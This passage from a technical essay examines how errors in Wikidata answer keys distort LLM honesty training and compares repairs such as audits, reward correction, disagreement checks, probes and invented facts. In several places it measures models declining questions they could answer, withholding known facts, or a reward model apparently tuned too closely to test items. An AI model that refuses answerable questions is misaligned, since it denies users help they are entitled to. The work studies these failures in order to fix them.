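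Researchers should therefore ask every copy of the model the same open questions in the same words, then repeat them in other wordings. When a copy declines a question, they should ask again for its best guess. If it then names the politician's children correctly, it has kept the knowledge and learned not to offer it. Researchers could also train a probe on the audited answers to look for knowledge that doesn't appear even in a guess. Where the original key has a wrong value, they should check whether a model that used to give the true answer now abstains or repeats the database's mistake.

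The audit wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose selective caution raised abstention on questions about children from 20% to 30%, while the other three rates stayed at 20%. A test with about 540 facts of each kind would detect the difference 80% of the time, by a standard calculation that treats all the answers as independent. Because both copies of the model answer the same questions, fewer facts might be enough. But training runs can differ by chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the training several times with each key.

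## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Checking every answer by hand would remove most of the errors in a key, but it is rarely practical. One person working full time would need about 25 years to check the 301,653 training questions in HonestyBench that draw on Wikidata, at ten minutes each. Less laborious repairs either improve the key or make training depend less on it.

### Clearer questions and fuller answers

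After the audit described in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li used a different repair for each kind of fault. Li corrected wrong values and added details to questions with ambiguous names. Li either dropped questions about disputed territory or kept Wikidata's choice. When a question had several right answers, Li told the judge to accept any of them.

Changing an answer in the key also changes the labels that depend on it. Li had to mark the six reference models again after each correction, and an honesty trainer would have to decide again whether the model "knows" the fact. This takes little work if the trainer has kept the model's replies. HonestyBench stores 21 replies to each question from each of its three models, so after a correction the trainer would only need to mark the stored replies again.

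Telling the judge to accept any right answer is not fully reliable, because the judge's own knowledge may have gaps. If the key lists only Anna Berg as a museum's founder, the judge can accept "Clara Holm" only if it has learned about Holm from another source. Adding the missing founders to the key avoids this problem, but someone has to find them.

Adding a detail to the question made some questions too easy for Li, who needed hard ones. About 30% of the hardest questions became easy enough to move down two levels, and another 5% gave inconsistent results, leaving about 65%. This matters less for honesty training, because a question that becomes easier once the model can tell which Putnam the question is about is a better test of what the model knows.

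Adding a date to the question can make some outdated entries usable. For example, "Los Gatos" is a correct answer to "Where was Roku's headquarters in 2016?" The trainer needs to know when the value was true, and Wikidata doesn't always record that. If the entry has a dated reference, the trainer could ask about that year instead. But people usually ask about the present, and a model trained on questions about 2016 may not learn when to doubt its knowledge of a company's current address.

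Wikidata's ranks take almost no effort to use. A trainer who takes only the best-ranked statements, and skips any with an end date, will avoid copying values that editors have marked as old or wrong. This doesn't help when a company has moved and nobody has recorded it. References can help settle conflicts between recorded values. Li chose the value with the most references and dropped questions that remained unresolved, but doesn't report how often that rule picked the right value. The rule could favor an old address, because editors have had longer to add references to it.

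### Keeping to reliable properties

Li's search for replacement questions provides the clearest evidence for any repair to a Wikidata key. Li drew candidates in several rounds and checked some of them on the web. Some rounds used a mix of properties, while two later rounds used only properties that had proved reliable.

| Candidates | Passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Mixed properties, four rounds | 18 of 27, 15 of 24, 21 of 29 and 18 of 28 (62–72%) |
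| Stricter filter for ambiguous names | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Seven reliable properties | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| The most reliable properties | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the mixed rounds, 72 of 108 candidates (67%) passed, compared with 29 of 30 (97%) in the two restricted rounds. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the 95% confidence interval for the restricted rounds extends down to about 83%. The ambiguity filter didn't seem to help much on its own, but 11 checks are too few to be sure.

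All the rounds together took about 10,000 calls to language models and 120 manual checks. The narrower range of questions is a bigger drawback. An answer key limited to river mouths and founding years gives a model no practice in judging whether it knows someone's employer or children. The model might apply what it learned from questions about rivers to questions about families, but Li was building a test and trained no models, so the pass rates don't measure whether it would.

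### Finding suspect answers through disagreement

A trainer can also look for wrong answers in the key by comparing it with the replies of many models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this with 114 models and 20,986 questions with fixed answer choices. They estimated each model's general ability, then flagged the questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the key.

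Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear answer had a wrong key. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made these judgments, using arguments from other strong models. Removing it from the group of 114 models barely changed the ranking, but it may still share biases with the others.

The method gets weaker with fewer models. Among the 100 questions it ranked most suspicious, the share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. A simpler method ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of its top 200 had wrong keys. A trainer could get most of the benefit without the statistical model if the ten models are strong enough.

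The method needs only a record of which models' answers matched the key, so it could also work on open questions built from Wikidata. It would probably flag Roku's old address if strong models answered "San Jose" and weaker ones "Los Gatos". If every model had learned the old address, all their answers would match the key and the method would miss the error. The method can also flag a correct key when strong models agree on a plausible mistake and weaker ones guess, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

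Wrong keys are harder to detect for obscure facts, because when no model matches the key, the key may be wrong or the question may be too difficult. Li used a basic disagreement filter that dropped any question a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The filter removed about 15% of candidates but missed all five questions whose answers Li later corrected, because no model had matched their keys.

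Comparing the models' answers with each other could help in such cases. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that when two models from different companies both missed an obscure question, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time on average. Suppose two models both fail to match the key on 1,000 questions, and 100 of the keys are wrong. If both models know the right answer to 60 of those 100 questions and otherwise agree 2% of the time, they will agree on about 79 questions, and about 60 of these will have a wrong key. This works only if the two models learned separately. ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, shared 36–50% of its errors with each of several models from other companies, perhaps because it was trained on text that such models wrote.

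A list of wrong answer keys can also show whether a model has learned the errors. On questions about which reply was better, one reward model (a program that scores other models' replies) agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, while similar programs agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that the first model had seen the test questions or had been tuned too closely to them. A trainer could run the same check on a model before and after honesty training.

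### Treating a missing fact as no label

For gaps in the database, the simplest repair is to leave any unlisted answer out of training. Training would then not penalize a model for naming Felix, whom Wikidata omits from Maria Keller's children, but it wouldn't penalize inventing a child either. If a listed answer earns a point and both an unlisted answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and may score better. To discourage guessing, the trainer would need other questions on which wrong answers can be penalized, such as birthplaces, and couldn't be sure that the model would become more cautious about naming children too.

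Statisticians have methods for data that contain some confirmed positive cases and many undecided ones. These methods don't treat an unlisted answer as false. Suppose Wikidata lists a share r of the true answers and no false ones. An answer with a chance p of being true then has a chance rp of being listed, so

p = (chance of being listed) / r.

A trainer who knew r could use this to estimate how often a kind of answer is true from how often Wikidata lists it. The simplest version assumes that every true fact is equally likely to be recorded, which is doubtful for Wikidata. Suppose a model names one child for each of 100 famous and 100 obscure people. It is right about 90 of the famous people and 40 of the obscure ones. Wikidata lists 72 of the 90 correct answers and 8 of the 40, or 62% overall. Dividing the 72% and 8% of answers listed in each group by that overall share gives an estimate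 of 117% for the famous people, which is impossible, and 13% for the obscure people, for whom the true figure is 40%. The model would learn to be overconfident about famous families and too cautious about obscure ones.

Estimating r separately for each group would fix the problem in this example, but someone would have to check a sample of facts from each group. Nobody seems to have tested this approach in honesty training.

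### Correcting the reward

A similar correction works when the key wrongly accepts some answers as well as wrongly rejecting others. Let m be the mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With a false rejection rate of α and a false acceptance rate of β, the average mark is β + (1 − α − β)p. The trainer replaces m with

m* = (m − β)/(1 − α − β),

whose average is exactly p, as long as α + β is below 1. If a wrong answer costs c points, the reward for answering changes from (1 + c)m − c to (1 + c)m* − c. Its new average is (1 + c)p − c, which is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That is t, the threshold for a perfect key.

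With c = 3 and 10% false rejection, a right mark would earn 1.44 points instead of 1, and a wrong mark would still lose 3. An answer that is certainly true would earn 0.9 × 1.44 − 0.1 × 3 = 1 point on average, as it would with a perfect key. The same replacement repairs the confidence reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which is again highest when the stated confidence equals p.

The correction depends on knowing the right error rates. Suppose false rejection averages 10% across a key but reaches 40% for one property. If the trainer uses the average, an answer about that property that the model is certain of gets an average corrected mark of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. This is below t = 0.75, so answering still loses a third of a point on average. The table shows how sure a model should be before it answers, with c = 3 and no false acceptance.

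| False rejection for the property | No correction | Corrected for a 10% average | Corrected for the property's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| 10% | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | never pays | never pays | 75% |

Using the average also does some damage for properties where the key is perfect, because it lowers the threshold to 68% and encourages guessing. Separate rates for each property avoid both problems but take more work. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, the trainer would need roughly 140 true answers, checked by hand. For 41 properties, that is more than 5,700. The trainer could reuse the checked facts for another model but would have to recalculate the error rates, because they depend on which facts the model knows.

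Even with the right rates, the correction can teach a model to withhold particular true answers. Wikidata lists Jonas and Lea but not Felix and Nina, so α is one half for a model that names Maria's children evenly. After the correction, "Jonas" earns 5 points and "Felix" loses 3, every time. The average is the intended 1 point, so across many families the model should start naming children again. But a model that memorizes which answers earned points will still learn not to say "Felix", so the correction works best for errors that the model can't memorize.

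This correction may also have little effect with standard GRPO, which can cancel a change in reward size just as it can cancel the penalty. The argument for the correction is algebraic and is not based on evidence from honesty training.

### Using fewer marked answers

A trainer who needs fewer marks can check each one more carefully. Ni and colleagues reduced the number to 1,000 by training in two stages. They first sampled 20 answers to each of more than 560,000 questions and measured how many agreed with the model's most likely answer. A small add-on to the model then learned, without an answer key, to predict this share from the question alone. In the second stage, the add-on learned from 1,000 questions how often the model's answers were right.

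One person would need about a month to check 1,000 questions at ten minutes each. In the first stage, sampling two answers per question worked as well as sampling 20. Without that stage, the average score with 1,000 marks fell from 84.4 to 73.4 on the five main test sets.

Each score is the percentage chance that the method assigns higher confidence to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 50. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last three question sets in the table take their facts from Wikidata.

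| Question set | Consistency alone | Two stages, 1,000 marks | Two stages, all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Natural Questions | 80.7 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| HotpotQA | 80.1 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| ParaRel | 62.9 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.4 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| PopQA | 70.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 |

Relying on consistency is risky because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The table's results for 2WikiMultihopQA support this concern. On that dataset, consistency was hardly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a model more than four times as large scored only 56.6.

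Errors in the key could explain part of this, because a true answer marked wrong may be just as consistent as one marked right, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. If consistency would score about 84 on these sets with a correct key, as it does on average on the first three, and 50 on true answers marked wrong, then about 62% of the answers marked wrong on ParaRel and 84% of those on 2WikiMultihopQA would have to be true to produce the observed scores. The audits of Wikidata suggest rates that high for only a few properties, so the model probably repeats many false answers.

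The 1,000 marks largely solved the problem, at least as measured by the key. The add-on may have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong, or which kinds the key marks wrong. Either would raise the score on ParaRel and 2WikiMultihopQA, because Ni and colleagues trained and tested on both. They used PopQA only for testing, but its key also comes from Wikidata and may have similar errors. Telling the two explanations apart would require a hand-checked test, and nobody has yet tried the method with 1,000 hand-checked marks.

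Errors in the answer key can affect the model again when a trainer uses confidence scores to decide when it should abstain. Ni and colleagues used a fifth of each test set to choose a cutoff score above which the model should answer. If the key wrongly rejected many true answers in that fifth, the cutoff would probably be too high, even if true answers had higher scores than false ones.

### Labels from the model's internal activity

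*Purging the Gray Zone* introduced GeoDe in April 2026. The method uses a probe of the model's internal activity to label questions as known or unknown to the model. The researchers trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to distinguish those the model answered correctly from the rest. They then applied it to other questions and kept only the quarter it classified most clearly. If the probe indicated that the model knew the answer, they trained the model to give the answer in the key. Otherwise, they trained it to say "I don't know".

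The researchers used a single score out of 100 that combined success at answering known questions with success at declining unknown ones. GeoDe scored higher than R-Tuning in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point.

| Model and test | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 77.6 |
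| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Some of the improvement is possible without a probe. The stricter version of R-Tuning, which filters questions using ten sampled answers, scored 76.2 and 60.0 with Qwen3-8B.

GeoDe discards three-quarters of the questions and can make a model more reluctant to answer. In a test that supplied a passage containing the answer, R-Tuning got 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong. GeoDe got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, so it lost almost four right answers for each wrong one it avoided. A version that examined the model's activity after the model had answered got more right (55.8%) with the same share wrong (9.2%).

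The method also depends on the key more than it first appears to. If the probe were trained on a Wikidata key that rejected most children's names, it could learn to classify any question about children as one the model can't answer. With scattered errors, the probe could work well and correctly detect that the model can answer where Roku is based, but the trainer would then teach the model the key's answer, "Los Gatos". Training on the model's own answer would avoid that but could reinforce the model's mistakes.

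### Searching the model's training text

A trainer can also label questions by searching the model's training text, if it is public. Kusuma and colleagues trained Pythia on labels from their search, but it improved only modestly. On a 0-to-100 scale that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong answers and needless refusals, R-Tuning scored 40.1, compared with 30.8 for the model with instructions alone.

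Their own system, RETAIN, scored 58.6. For each question, it searches the training text, retrieves up to ten documents and answers "I don't know" if none seems to contain the answer. It also declined to answer 88% of a separate set of 930 unanswerable questions. But much of the improvement came from letting the model read the documents, so RETAIN is closer to a search system than to a model that has learned to recognize which questions it can't answer from memory.

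Preparing 207 billion tokens of text for this kind of search took 240 hours on three high-end processors. Many recent models train on trillions of tokens, and most developers don't publish their training text, so few outsiders could use this method.

Searching the training text for the key's answer doesn't remove the dependence on the key either. Suppose the key says a college was founded in 2015, but every document in the training text gives the correct year, 2017. The search would find no support for 2015, and the question would be labeled "I don't know". If the key wrongly places Roku in Los Gatos and old documents do too, the search would confirm the mistake. Searching for the model's own answer instead would help with the college but not with Roku.

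### Invented facts

The most thorough way to avoid database errors is to train on facts the trainer has made up. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues did this in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) by giving a model two removable add-ons. The first learns facts about invented people, such as that Mira Telka is an astrophysicist. The second learns to answer questions while the first is attached.

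The researchers also teach abstention by making a version of the first add-on without the fact and training the second add-on to say "I don't know" when that version is attached. The trainer decides what is true and which facts the model is taught, so the labels don't depend on database entries that could be missing or out of date. A label can still be wrong if the first add-on fails to learn a fact, but this seems uncommon. In a test with new invented people, the model gave the answer stored in the attached add-on about 95% of the time.

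The researchers then remove the first add-on and keep the second, which should now make the model rely on its own knowledge of real people and things. They test this on PopQA with Llama 3 8B and compare it with R-Tuning's approach on real questions.

| Result on PopQA | R-Tuning's approach | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered correctly | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Known questions declined | 35.5% | 33.6% |
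| Unknown questions declined | 85.3% | 85.6% |

All three changes are small improvements, and the model still declined a third of the questions it could answer. Skipping the first add-on would be a serious mistake. When Liu and colleagues trained a model directly on invented biographies, only 15% of the claims in its biographies of real people were correct. The figure was 33% with ordinary training on real biographies and 45% with the method and two add-ons, although the biographies from that method contained about a quarter fewer claims.

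Tests that ask about real people still need an answer key of real facts. Liu and colleagues found many ambiguous questions in PopQA, including one that asked which country Oxford is in, where the intended Oxford was a city in Ohio. They clarified or removed these questions, but that wouldn't correct a missing or outdated entry. If the model knew a fact that Wikidata lacked, the test would probably class the question as unknown to the model and give credit for "I don't know".
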